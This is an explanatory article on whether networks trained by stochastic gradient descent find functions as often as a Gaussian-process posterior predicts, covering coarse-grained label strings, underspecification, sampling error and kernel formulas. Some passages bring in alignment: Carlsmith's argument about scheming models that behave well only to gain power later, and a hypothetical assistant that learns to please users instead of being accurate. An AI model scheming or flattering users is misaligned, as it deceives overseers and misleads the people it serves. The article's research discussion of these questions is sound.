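# Do trained neural networks produce functions as often as a Gaussian-process posterior predicts?

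## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

A neural network computes a function determined by its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random parameter values and changes them in small steps, each computed on a random batch of examples, until the network reproduces the examples' labels. Two training runs that differ only in their random start can both get every training label right and still disagree about other inputs, so training yields a distribution over functions. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) measured that distribution for several small classification problems by training the same network many thousands of times and counting how often each function appeared. They compared the counts with the probability that Bayesian inference gives each function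 when the untrained network supplies the starting point, which can be predicted without training. The two sets of probabilities were close, and researchers still disagree about how much follows from that.

### The puzzle

Modern neural networks usually have many more parameters than training examples. According to classical learning theory, models this flexible should fit their training data but do badly on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on completely random labels and still reached zero training error. The networks did no better than chance on test images, since there was nothing to learn. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, could even fit labels attached to random pixels. Limited capacity therefore can't explain why networks trained on properly labelled data don't simply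 memorise it.

Among the functions that fit a training set perfectly, those that do badly on new examples far outnumber those that do well. Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, gives a count in *All of Joar Skalse's Comments + Replies*, a page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. His example is a task with ten classes, 50,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. There are 10^60,000 ways to label all the examples, and 10^10,000 of them agree with every training label. A labeling picked at random from those 10^10,000 should get about a tenth of the test examples right, the same as guessing, whereas trained networks routinely do far better.

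To find one of the few good functions, a learner needs an inductive bias, meaning something that makes it favour some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. Chris Mingard's blog post *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian* illustrates this by fitting curves to five points that lie near a sine curve. A polynomial of degree 5 has six parameters, so the points almost determine it, and it lands fairly close to the sine curve. A polynomial of degree 50 can pass through the same points in a huge number of ways, and the fitting procedure returns a poor one. A network with more than 10,000 parameters produces a simple curve that isn't a sine but is better than the degree-50 polynomial, even though its parameter count would suggest a worse result. When Mingard added more points, the same network fitted those too, which shows that it could have produced a more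 complicated curve for the original five.

Mingard and colleagues separate this puzzle from the more practical question of how to improve a network that already generalises reasonably well. Much of the research on the benefits of SGD addresses the practical question. They cite Keskar and colleagues (2016), who found that training with small batches of data beat training with large batches by up to 5%. That gain is useful, but it does not explain why a network that could have done no better than guessing gets most of the test set right.

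### Two places to look for the bias

The optimiser is one candidate, because SGD's starting point, the slopes it follows and its noise might lead it to some of the fitting functions far more readily than others. Soudry and colleagues (2018) proved a result of this kind for logistic regression, a very simple classifier. On data that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, although the training objective contains no term for the margin. Other researchers have argued that noise steers SGD towards flat regions, where small changes to the parameters hardly alter the error, and that networks there generalise better.

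The other candidate is the untrained network, meaning its architecture and the distribution from which its initial parameters are drawn. Many parameter settings give the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. If functions that generalise well take up most of the region of parameter space where training error is zero, almost any method of finding a fit would usually find a good one. Gradient descent would then need no advantage over other methods except speed. Later work calls this the volume hypothesis.

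The optimiser and the architecture could both contribute to generalisation, and there is experimental evidence for each. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that widening a network improved generalisation under SGD but mostly did not affect randomly sampled networks, which suggests that the optimiser contributes something. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, still describe the optimiser explanation as the prevailing view. In their experiments, with 30 to 600 training examples, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. If that pattern holds, some of the conflict between experiments comes from differences in training set size.

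Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have their own reason to care which of the fitting functions training selects. Many functions behave well on the examples developers can check, and some of those behave badly elsewhere. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, and that a bias towards simple solutions is then a hazard, because many datasets meant to convey complex human values may also lead to a simplistic and dangerous alternative. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites the work of Mingard and colleagues in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, which considers whether training might produce a model that behaves well only in order to gain power later. Part of his answer depends on whether SGD favours simple functions. If SGD is roughly a Bayesian sampler, evidence about untrained networks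 is also evidence about what training selects, so researchers could study the bias before training anything. If the bias comes from the optimiser instead, the choice of batch size or learning rate (the size of each training step) becomes part of the safety problem.

### The quantities

The *parameter-function map* M takes each complete setting θ of the network's parameters to the function f_θ that the network computes at that setting. In these experiments, a function is a finite list of labels on a fixed set of inputs, so the same function can turn up more than once and one can count how often it does.

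Now draw θ at random from an initialisation distribution P_par, typically a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution for each parameter separately. The *prior* P(f) is the probability that the resulting network computes f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] P_par(θ) dθ

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 where the statement in brackets is true and 0 elsewhere, so the integral adds up the probability of every parameter setting that yields f. One can picture P(f) as the volume of parameter space that yields f, with more weight on regions where random initialisation often lands. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work in which any reasonable choice of the initialisation distribution P_par gave much the same P(f), at least for networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

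The training set S enters through a very blunt *likelihood*, the 0-1 likelihood. P(S|f) is 1 if f gives the correct label to every example in S, and 0 if it gets even one wrong. It makes no allowance for noisy labels. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*:

P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

Here P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit S. The formula gives a posterior probability of P(f)/P(S) for a function that fits S and zero for any other function. Since P(S) is the same for every function, if one fitting function has a thousand times the prior probability of another, it also has a thousand times the posterior probability. Any bias among the functions that fit S therefore comes from the prior.

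P_B(f|S) can be estimated without computing any gradients. One draws parameters at random, discards the draw if the network mislabels any example in the training set S, and otherwise records the function the network computes. As the number of draws grows, the fraction of recorded functions equal to f approaches P_B(f|S). Suppose 1,000 of ten million draws fit S, and 600 of those compute the same function f. Then P(S) is about 0.0001, P(f) is about 0.00006, and P_B(f|S) is about 0.6.

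The *optimiser probability* P_OPT(f|S) comes from doing what practitioners actually do. Draw initial parameters θ_i, train until the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training data) at which the network labels all of S correctly, and record the function at the final parameters θ_f. In symbols:

P_OPT(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[M(θ_f) = f] P_OPT(θ_f|θ_i, S) P̃_par(θ_i) dθ_i dθ_f

The middle factor is the probability that training from θ_i stops at θ_f. The last factor is the initialisation distribution, written with a tilde because it may not match P_par exactly. Mingard and colleagues discard runs that fail to reach a perfect fit within a set number of steps. When the optimiser is plain SGD, they write P_SGD(f|S).

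P_B weighs a function by the parameter settings that compute it, and P_OPT weighs it by the starting points from which training leads to it, its "basin of attraction". These could easily differ. A function might occupy a large region of parameter space that gradient descent seldom enters, or a tiny region that training reaches from many starting points. Mingard and colleagues therefore make the similarity of P_B and P_SGD their main question. They reason that broad similarity across many networks and datasets would mean that the prior mostly sets the inductive bias, and that a significant difference would make SGD an important source of it. But a difference would not by itself show that SGD is why networks generalise, because an optimiser could depart from the posterior in ways that leave accuracy unchanged or lower it.

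### Why a Gaussian process comes in

This draw-and-discard procedure, called rejection sampling, is impractical for real datasets because one success takes 1/P(S) draws on average. If random networks were equally likely to give an image either of two labels, fitting 32 examples would take about four billion draws. Fitting 10,000 training images, the number that Mingard and colleagues used for handwritten digits, would take about 10^3010. Real networks need fewer draws because some functions are much more probable than others, but Mingard and colleagues still describe the time needed as infeasible. Peleg and Hein did sample networks at random, but with only two classes and at most a few dozen training examples. Direct sampling also works for very small networks, and Valle-Pérez and colleagues used it in 2018 on one with true-or-false inputs.

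For anything larger, researchers need a way to estimate the posterior without relying on a lucky draw. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For any finite list of inputs, the outputs of a randomly drawn function follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the outputs for each pair of inputs tend to vary together. For example, two similar pictures of a 7 will usually get similar outputs. Radford Neal proved in 1994 that a network with a single hidden layer and independent random weights becomes a Gaussian process as the layer grows infinitely wide. Later work extended the result to deeper networks and other architectures.

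Normal distributions are easy to condition on data. Given target values for the training examples, algebra delivers the distribution of outputs on other inputs, and nobody has to wait for a random network to hit on 10,000 correct labels. (Class labels, as opposed to numerical targets, require a further approximation.)

The computed posterior, though convenient, belongs to an idealised, infinitely wide network, while the networks that SGD trains are finite. Pakman and colleagues list infinite width among the "strong assumptions" behind the 2020 conclusion and object that such approximations do not directly apply to practical networks. The objection is fair, but how much it weakens the conclusion depends on how closely a randomly sampled finite network matches its Gaussian process, which can be measured.

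### The claim

Mingard and colleagues conclude that the posterior is "the first order determinant" of what SGD finds, but that "second order differences that are sensitive to hyperparameter tuning" remain (hyperparameters are settings such as batch size and learning rate). They kept this wording when the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2021. They think networks with so many parameters generalise mainly because the parameter-function map is strongly biased, rather than because of any special property of SGD.

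"First order" agreement here means that a function's posterior probability and the probability that SGD finds it are close on a logarithmic scale. Posterior probabilities can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude among functions that fit the same training set, so 1% and 3% count as agreeing.

Ard Louis, the last author of the 2020 paper, distinguishes two hypotheses that are easily confused (Louis 2024). The first is that the parameter-function map is exponentially biased towards simple functions, and that this bias promotes good generalisation. The second is that the map is the primary source of inductive bias in trained networks, and that the optimiser and the training objective add only small corrections. Comparing P_SGD with P_B tests the second hypothesis, which could be true even if the first were false. SGD might closely track a posterior that favoured complicated functions, in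 which case the trained networks would generalise badly on ordinary data.

The second-order part may matter more for alignment. A first-order match might let someone predict that a language model will answer an unfamiliar question in grammatical sentences. It is harder to predict whether the model will admit ignorance or invent an answer if both behaviours have a sizeable posterior probability. A threefold difference barely shows on a plot that spans many orders of magnitude, but it would matter a great deal if it applied to the probability of a dangerous function.

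### What "Bayesian" means here

Mingard's blog post circulated under the title "Neural Networks Are Fundamentally Bayesian", without the "almost", and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that the title had made him think of something very different. He thought that calling SGD Bayesian because it finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume was a little like calling Martin Luther King a criminal, which is accurate under a narrow definition but misleading. He granted that the comparison was exaggerated. Skalse partly agreed. He replied that the phrase could be mildly misleading, and that he had originally wanted to describe the idea geometrically, before the group settled on the language of probability.

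He also noted that the correspondence holds only for some initialisation distributions. If every run starts with all parameters at zero, the prior puts all its weight on one function. A Bayesian posterior cannot give weight to a function with zero prior probability, however much data there is. SGD would certainly not behave like a sampler from that posterior.

In these experiments, "Bayesian" describes a population of training runs. Each run produces one function, as a single draw from the posterior would, and the resulting network need not contain a spread of beliefs. It could be badly overconfident without contradicting the result. Mingard and colleagues see a use for their finding in measuring uncertainty with groups of networks. If separate runs resemble separate draws from the posterior, there is more reason to use disagreement among them to gauge how uncertain a prediction is.

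Skalse argues that exact Bayesian inference would not necessarily generalise better than SGD, because SGD could roughly follow the prior and still add a small bias of its own towards simple functions.

The comparison also concerns functions, and a similar claim about parameters would be stronger. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's *Almost Bayesian* studies parameters. It calls the relation between SGD and Bayesian sampling a long-standing open question, and derives that, for reasonable hyperparameters, SGD run for long enough settles locally into a tempered posterior (one that is sharper or flatter than the original), if it settles at all. Mingard and colleagues' claim requires less, because SGD and random sampling can produce the same functions equally often even if SGD halts at the edge of the zero-error region while random draws land all over it.

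## What counts as the same function?

Counting how often training produces each function only makes sense if separate runs can produce the same one. They almost never do if "the same" means giving the same output for every possible input. For handwritten digits, Mingard and colleagues mainly used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, or about 1.9 million parameters. Two trained copies of this network would almost certainly label some smudged or half-drawn digit differently.

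Nobody could check a function on every possible image. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 pixels in 256 shades of grey, so there are about 10^1888 possible images, nearly all of them meaningless static. The number of ways to sort them into two classes is 2 raised to that number. If pixels can take any real value, there are uncountably many functions.

### Functions as strings of labels

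Mingard and colleagues therefore record only a small part of each function. They fix a set E of held-out inputs, usually 100 test images, and merge the ten digits into two classes, even (0) and odd (1). Once a run labels the whole training set S correctly, they record a 1 for each image in E on which the network's output is positive and a 0 for each of the others. They count the resulting string of 100 0s and 1s as the function. (Formally, a function also includes the labels on S, but every run they count gets those right, so only the labels on E can differ.)

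Suppose E held three images: a clear 4, a clear 7 and a badly written 9. A run that gets all three right has the string 011, and one that mistakes the 9 for a 4 has 010. All runs with the string 011 count as the same function, even if they would classify a fourth image differently. The string also doesn't record the network's confidence, since an output barely above zero and a very large one both become a 1. The paper's term for restricting functions to a few inputs is "coarse-graining", which physicists use for describing a system at a lower resolution.

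With 100 images there are 2^100 possible strings, about 1.3 × 10^30, and a network this flexible could in principle produce any of them while fitting S. If all the strings were equally likely, a million runs would almost certainly give a million different ones. Repeated strings are therefore evidence of a strong bias, even without a comparison to a posterior.

A string also carries much more information than a test score. There are 4,950 ways to mislabel exactly two images out of 100, so two methods that both average two errors could favour entirely different strings. Matching probabilities string by string is therefore much harder than matching accuracy.

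A string with fewer errors doesn't necessarily come from a better network, though. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 runs that fine-tuned (further trained) the language model BERT-base on the same task. The 15% of runs that did best on one set of examples beat the average by only 0.09% on a second set. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80% between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of error over the whole distribution of examples was only 0.21%. For the larger BERT-large, the two figures were 2.24% and 2.08%, so most of that variation reflected real differences between the networks. A digit network with no errors on E may likewise be no better at reading digits than one with two errors.

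### Why E has to be small

Estimating a string's probability by counting requires seeing the string more than once. Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, so anything much rarer than one in a million is too rare to measure this way, and longer strings are rarer. If trained networks gave each image its most popular label 98% of the time, independently of the other images, the most common string for 100 images would have a probability of 0.98^100, or about 13%. That probability would fall to 1.8% with 200 images, about one in 600 million with 1,000, and about 10^-88 with all 10,000 of MNIST's test images, so no string would ever repeat.

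The paper's rule of thumb is that doubling E roughly squares the number of samples needed. If a string turns up once in 1,000 runs, its counterpart on twice as many images turns up about once in a million. Mingard and colleagues suggest estimating the highest probabilities for larger image sets by multiplying the probabilities from smaller ones, which is reasonable only if errors on different images are roughly independent.

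The need for repeats also affected the tasks they could study. For a collection of film reviews, they cut E to 50 reviews, trained on 45,000 and removed the most common words from the text so that some strings would repeat often enough to count. The method works when trained networks nearly all agree on most of E, because when they often disagree, almost every run yields a new string and there is little to compare.

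### Why test data comes in at all

A commenter on the Alignment Forum was puzzled that the experiments used a test set. P_B(f|S) and P_OPT(f|S) are defined in terms of the network and the training set, so the claim that they are nearly equal should not depend on test data. If the experiments compared the probabilities that the two methods give to the correct test labels, they would be measuring something different and perhaps irrelevant. The commenter's charitable guess was that the experiments ignored the test labels and used the test images only as inputs on which to compare functions.

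Skalse replied that the guess was basically right. The claim itself isn't meant to depend on test data, but any given function on the full input space would never show up twice, so an experiment needs some way "to lump the functions together into sensible buckets". He and his co-authors grouped functions by their outputs on images that they had not used in training.

This answers the part of the objection that concerns labels. If every correct answer for E were reversed, each run would still produce the same string, so each string would appear just as often. The correct answers matter only afterwards, when the authors count each function's errors. The choice of images does matter, because it determines which functions count as the same. Skalse seems to regard some such choice as unavoidable. In a separate comment on the logical lunatic page, about measuring the complexity of functions, he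 wrote that estimating probabilities by sampling basically requires dividing up the function space, and he asked for concrete suggestions for avoiding this.

### What the grouping hides

If two methods agree on fine groups of functions, they must also agree on any coarser groups made by merging them. The probability of a coarse group c is the sum of the probabilities of the fine groups f inside it, so

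|P_B(c|S) − P_SGD(c|S)| ≤ Σ |P_B(f|S) − P_SGD(f|S)|

where the sum runs over every f in c. Differences inside a group can cancel when one adds them up, but they can't grow. This is a simple case of the *data-processing inequality*, which holds that discarding or rearranging information can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. It works in one direction only. Two methods can agree perfectly on the coarse groups and disagree by any amount inside them.

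Take two inputs, A and B, and suppose that both methods always label A as 0 but differ about B:

| Labels for (A, B) | Training | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50% | 90% |
| (0, 1) | 50% | 10% |
| A is 0, B ignored | 100% | 100% |

The agreement is perfect when E contains only A, however many training runs are done, but when E also contains B, a few dozen runs are enough to show the difference.

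Comparing average predictions for A and B separately can also miss a difference between training and the posterior. Suppose training yields (0, 0) half the time and (1, 1) half the time, while the posterior is split evenly between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each image gets the label 1 half the time under both methods, yet the two methods never produce the same function. Comparing whole strings would reveal this difference.

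How much the hidden disagreement matters depends on what kind of input B is. The images in E come from the same dataset as the training images, so they probably include the common kinds. Mingard and colleagues also saw close agreement on other test sets. Rare kinds are easy to miss. If one image in 1,000 belongs to a kind on which the methods disagree, a random set of 100 images contains none of that kind about 90% of the time. A kind that never occurs in the dataset will be missing from E however large E is.

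In a comment on the logical lunatic page, Skalse describes a task where this could easily happen. A simple network has to copy a number written in binary. If trained only on odd numbers, it will not reliably copy even ones. The last binary digit of an odd number is always 1, so the training data cannot distinguish a network that copies the last digit from one that always writes a 1. Adding more odd numbers to E would not distinguish them either.

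### Retrained networks on unusual inputs

Large differences of this kind occur between ordinary training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs started from the same pre-trained model and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, and pairs of runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

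They then tested the runs on sentences built to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the same words appear in both sentences will predict that it does. When the subject and object were swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs, with a mean of 19%, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the first sentence was in the passive voice, every run scored 4% or less, so runs can agree on inputs far from the training data, even when they are wrong.

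Two runs that agree on 93.1% of examples would give identical labels to 100 randomly chosen examples less than once in a thousand tries. Counting matching 100-label strings would therefore be close to hopeless on this task, even though the accuracies all lie within about one percentage point.

A year later, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar behaviour in models for image classification, medical imaging and language. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary held-out data. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets all of a run's random choices. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of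 about 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

The same networks also labelled ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings. Pairs of networks disagreed on 51% of these pictures, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of that increase is expected because the networks labelled only 26% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly, and with many possible wrong labels, two networks that are both wrong can easily disagree. But their accuracies varied more than they would have if the errors had been randomly distributed among the networks, so some networks seemed to be systematically better than others.

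Networks much simpler than ResNet-50 can also diverge from run to run. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a network whose single hidden layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the output weights. Theorists often use it as a simplified model of very wide networks. As the numbers of units, examples and input dimensions all grow, any two random draws of the hidden layer lead to the same error on ordinary data. Yet a small, suitably chosen shift of the inputs can roughly triple one network's error while barely affecting the other's. This difference comes entirely from the random hidden weights, not from SGD noise.

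Newer experiments include enough trained copies to show how the results are distributed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on addition problems of up to length 35, then tested them at length 40. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer sums fairly well and one that handled them badly. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of error. Larger models were in the successful cluster more often.

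A single run can also change its behaviour on unusual inputs while its accuracy on ordinary ones stays the same. In the grammar experiments of *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), accuracy on ordinary sentences was steady during training and similar across seeds. On sentences unlike the training data, some runs settled on one simple rule, based on either sentence structure or word order, while others kept moving back and forth between the two. If training stops at the first perfect fit, as it usually does for Mingard and colleagues, the rule that one of these unstable runs appears to have learned could depend on when it stopped, and an E made of ordinary inputs would not reveal the difference.

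Larger language models appear more consistent across seeds. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 full pre-training runs at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training went much the same way for nearly all seeds, with a few outliers. The paper measured performance on later tasks, learned linguistic representations and the phases of training. High consistency on these measures is compatible with the splits that McCoy and Zhao found on specially chosen inputs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much the predicted probabilities for each word or word fragment differ between seeds. After diverging early in training, larger models became more alike again, but smaller ones never did. Size may therefore reduce the differences between seeds, but models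 still converged more slowly and less reliably on rare words and content words, for which they had fewer examples, than on frequent words and function words such as "the".

These experiments all compare training runs with one another, so none of them shows that SGD departs from the Bayesian posterior. If the posterior is split 50/50 on some unusual input, an optimiser that follows it exactly will also produce runs that split 50/50. The experiments show that training can easily reach many functions that behave nearly the same on ordinary inputs, and that behaviour on ordinary inputs often does not determine behaviour on unusual ones. Close agreement between P_SGD and P_B on E is therefore weak evidence about how often each method would choose one of those functions over another.

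### Inferring learned goals

The gap matters most to anyone trying to work out what goal a trained system has acquired. Suppose developers reward an assistant for accurate answers, and in every training example the accurate answer is also the one the user likes to hear. The goals "be accurate" and "please the user" then produce identical behaviour on S and on any E drawn from the same source, so they belong to the same group. As in the example with A and B, the posterior could put 90% of that group's probability on accuracy while SGD produced it only half the time, and the measured agreement would still be perfect. So a match on E doesn't justify using the untrained network to estimate how likely training is to produce each goal.

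A more informative test would put inputs in E on which the candidate goals recommend different answers. These inputs would not need an answer key, because the grouping ignores the correct labels. E could even be a single well-chosen input, which would divide the runs into two groups, and 100 runs would easily distinguish a 50% share from a 90% share. The posterior would have to be estimated on that same input, where a Gaussian process that predicts well on ordinary images might not be accurate.

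Choosing the inputs is harder, because someone first has to think of the rival goals and may miss the one that matters. Even if they think of it, the label on a test input records only what the network did. For example, an assistant that tells a user an unwelcome truth might be aiming at accuracy, or it might have learned that this sort of user likes bluntness.

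## How are the two probabilities estimated?

Estimating the optimiser probability requires only a very large number of training runs, but calculating the posterior probability requires theory. Mingard and colleagues calculate it in two ways, depending on the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Mean-squared error (MSE) is the average squared gap between a network's outputs and numerical targets. Cross-entropy (CE), the usual loss for classification, penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. The Gaussian-process posterior has an exact formula for MSE but not for CE. Their approximation for CE seems to have been too low by a factor of about 100,000 in one case.

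### Counting trained networks

Every run starts from new random parameters. For fully connected networks, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below, Mingard and colleagues draw the weights from a bell curve with its extremes cut off. The curve's standard deviation is 1/√w, where w is the width of the layer, so it is about 0.03 for a layer of 1,024 units. The biases (constants that the units add to their inputs) all start at zero. Other kinds of layer start with the default values in Keras, a software library.

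Training then continues to the first perfect fit on the training set S. Plain SGD uses batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.01. The researchers record the string of labels on the held-out images E and start again with new parameters but the same S and E. If k out of n successful runs end in the string f, the estimate is

P_OPT(f|S) ≈ k/n

Training with MSE takes longer, so some MSE experiments had far fewer runs than the usual 10,000 or more. The one on film reviews had only 2,200.

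Runs that never reach a perfect fit do not count towards n. Leaving them out makes the estimates add up to 1, but it also means that P_OPT describes only the runs that succeed. Suppose 500 of 1,000 runs are heading for function A and 500 for function B, but half of B's runs never reach a perfect fit. A's estimated probability is then 500/750, or 67%, even though only half of all runs were heading for A.

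On some tasks, training fails so often that researchers have to change the optimiser. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, made an earlier comparison of this kind using a small network with seven true-or-false inputs. Plain SGD often failed to fit the training set even after many thousands of steps, so they used Adam, a popular variant of SGD, and a modified SGD that picks recently misclassified examples more often. Their results therefore don't directly show what plain SGD would do.

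Stopping at the first perfect fit can also leave the network's outputs for some training examples barely on the correct side of zero. Mingard and colleagues therefore repeated some experiments with "overtraining", in which training continues, usually for 64 epochs, after the network fits S.

### How precise the counts are

If a fairly rare function turns up k times, the relative sampling error in its estimated probability is about 1/√k. That is 1% for a function seen 10,000 times, 10% for one seen 100 times and 32% for one seen 10 times. An error of 32% is hardly visible on a plot that covers several orders of magnitude.

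Estimates based on fewer than about 10 appearances are misleading as well as noisy. A function with a true probability of one in ten million has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a million runs. If it appears once, its estimated probability is one in a million, ten times too high. There may be a great many functions this rare, and the plot shows only those that happened to appear. Mingard and colleagues therefore place functions seen fewer than 10 times on the axes of their plots, so that they are visible but don't look like measurements. They still include these functions in the average error.

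With fewer runs, the cut-off excludes more of the rare functions. With a million runs, the rarest function that counts as measured has a probability of about 10^-5. With 10,000 runs it is 10^-3, so the comparison covers three orders of magnitude at most. If a function never appears in n runs, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, but counting can't distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero at these sample sizes.

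All of these errors concern the randomness of the runs. Every run in an experiment uses the same S and E, so more runs can't show how much the result depends on those particular images.

### From random weights to a kernel

Mingard and colleagues estimate the posterior using the Gaussian process that matches the network at infinite width, called its neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). They only need to calculate its kernel.

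*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) shows how to calculate the Gaussian process's covariance for a deep network one layer at a time. The input to each unit is the sum of the outputs of the units in the layer below, each multiplied by a random weight. If the layer is wide and the weights are independent, this sum follows a normal distribution, by the central limit theorem. Feeding two images into the same random network produces two such sums, which follow a joint normal distribution. The variance of each sum and the covariance between them are enough to describe this distribution, and these three numbers determine the same three for the next layer.

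Let each weight have variance σ_w² divided by the number of inputs to its unit, and let each bias have variance σ_b². For inputs x and x′ with d pixels, the calculation starts from

K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x′)/d

where x · x′ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel and adds up the results. Each hidden layer of ReLU units then changes the kernel according to

Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) Kˡ⁻¹(x′, x′)) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

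where θ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation in the previous layer:

cos θ = Kˡ⁻¹(x, x′) / √(Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) Kˡ⁻¹(x′, x′))

A network with two hidden layers needs this step twice. If two images share no bright pixels, so that x · x′ is zero, and the network has no biases, their correlation is 0 before the first hidden layer, 1/π (about 0.32) after it, and about 0.49 after the second. So a random network tends to give somewhat similar outputs even to such different images. Lee and colleagues note that in very deep ReLU networks the correlation between any two inputs approaches 1, so the kernel carries almost no information about the images.

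Calculating the kernel requires neither labels nor training. (A different kernel, the neural tangent kernel, describes gradient descent.) Some architectures have no convenient formula for the kernel, but it is an average over random networks, so one can estimate it by sampling them. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), which estimates P(f) in the same way as Mingard and colleagues, uses such an empirical kernel for ResNet50, a deep image classifier.

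Valle Pérez and colleagues tested how well the Gaussian process describes a finite network on 10 images of handwritten digits. They drew ten million samples from a network with two hidden layers of 784 units and ten million from the matching Gaussian process. The frequencies agreed extremely well for strings that appeared in both samples. This is encouraging, but the main experiments used far more images (10,100).

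### An exact posterior for squared error

For MSE, the labels become numerical targets, −1 for even digits and +1 for odd ones. Lee and colleagues describe treating classification in this way as less principled than using a proper classification model, but it makes exact Bayesian inference possible. The calculation assumes that each target equals the network's output plus a little random noise with variance σ². The likelihood of the training set is then

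P(S|f) = ∏ᵢ (1/√(2πσ²)) exp(−(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²/(2σ²))

where the product runs over the training examples, and f here stands for the real-valued output before it becomes a label. The equation printed in the paper by Mingard and colleagues lacks the minus sign in the exponent. Without it, functions would become more likely the further they were from their targets, and with the small σ² they chose there would generally be no valid posterior to sample from. The omission is almost certainly a misprint that didn't affect the results.

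Write K_SS for the table of kernel values between all pairs of training images, K_ES for the values between held-out and training images, K_SE for the same table with rows and columns swapped, and K_EE for the values among the held-out images. Given the vector of training targets y, the outputs on E follow a normal distribution with

mean = K_ES (K_SS + σ²I)⁻¹ y

covariance = K_EE − K_ES (K_SS + σ²I)⁻¹ K_SE

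where I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted combination of the training targets, and training images that resemble a test image generally have more influence on its prediction. The covariance describes the uncertainty that remains, including how errors on different images go together.

To estimate the probability of each string, Mingard and colleagues draw 100 outputs at a time from the distribution, convert them to labels, and count the strings as they did for trained networks. The hard part is solving equations that involve a 10,000-by-10,000 table, but they only have to do this once. Each draw after that takes little computation, so they could take a million or even ten million. These counts have the same sampling errors as the counts of trained networks.

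They set σ² to 0.002 to imitate a network that SGD has trained to a small MSE. The standard deviation is then about 0.045, so the likelihood falls steeply once an output is more than about 0.1 from its target. But they stop training once every output has the right sign. A network could stop with an output of 0.3 for an odd digit, which counts as a perfect fit in the experiment but is very unlikely under the posterior.

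### The same data under two likelihoods

The MSE calculation yields a different posterior from the one given by the 0-1 likelihood, which depends only on whether every training label is correct. Both posteriors are easy to work out exactly when there is one training point and one test point.

Let u be the output at the training point and v the output at the test point. Suppose that, before training, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. We want the probability that the test label is positive, given that the training label is positive.

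Under the 0-1 likelihood, the only information is that u is above zero. The probability that two such outputs are both positive is 1/4 + arcsin(0.8)/2π. Dividing by 1/2, the probability that u is positive, gives

P(v > 0 | u > 0) = 1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π ≈ 0.795

Under the MSE likelihood, the training point has a target of 1. The formulas above give v a mean of 0.8/1.002, or about 0.798, and a variance of 1 − 0.64/1.002, or about 0.361. The standard deviation is about 0.601, so zero lies 1.33 standard deviations below the mean, and v is positive with probability of about 0.908.

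The answers differ because the MSE likelihood keeps u close to 1, while the 0-1 likelihood averages over all positive values of u, and u is below 1 about two-thirds of the time. The test output is positive 91% of the time when u is 1, but only 55% of the time when u is 0.1.

The MSE probability isn't always the higher of the two. If the outputs had a standard deviation of 10 before training, a target of 1 would be close to zero by comparison, and the MSE probability would fall to 0.553. The 0-1 probability would still be 0.795, because multiplying all the outputs by 10 doesn't change their signs. Unlike the 0-1 posterior, the MSE posterior therefore depends on how large the random network's outputs are relative to the targets.

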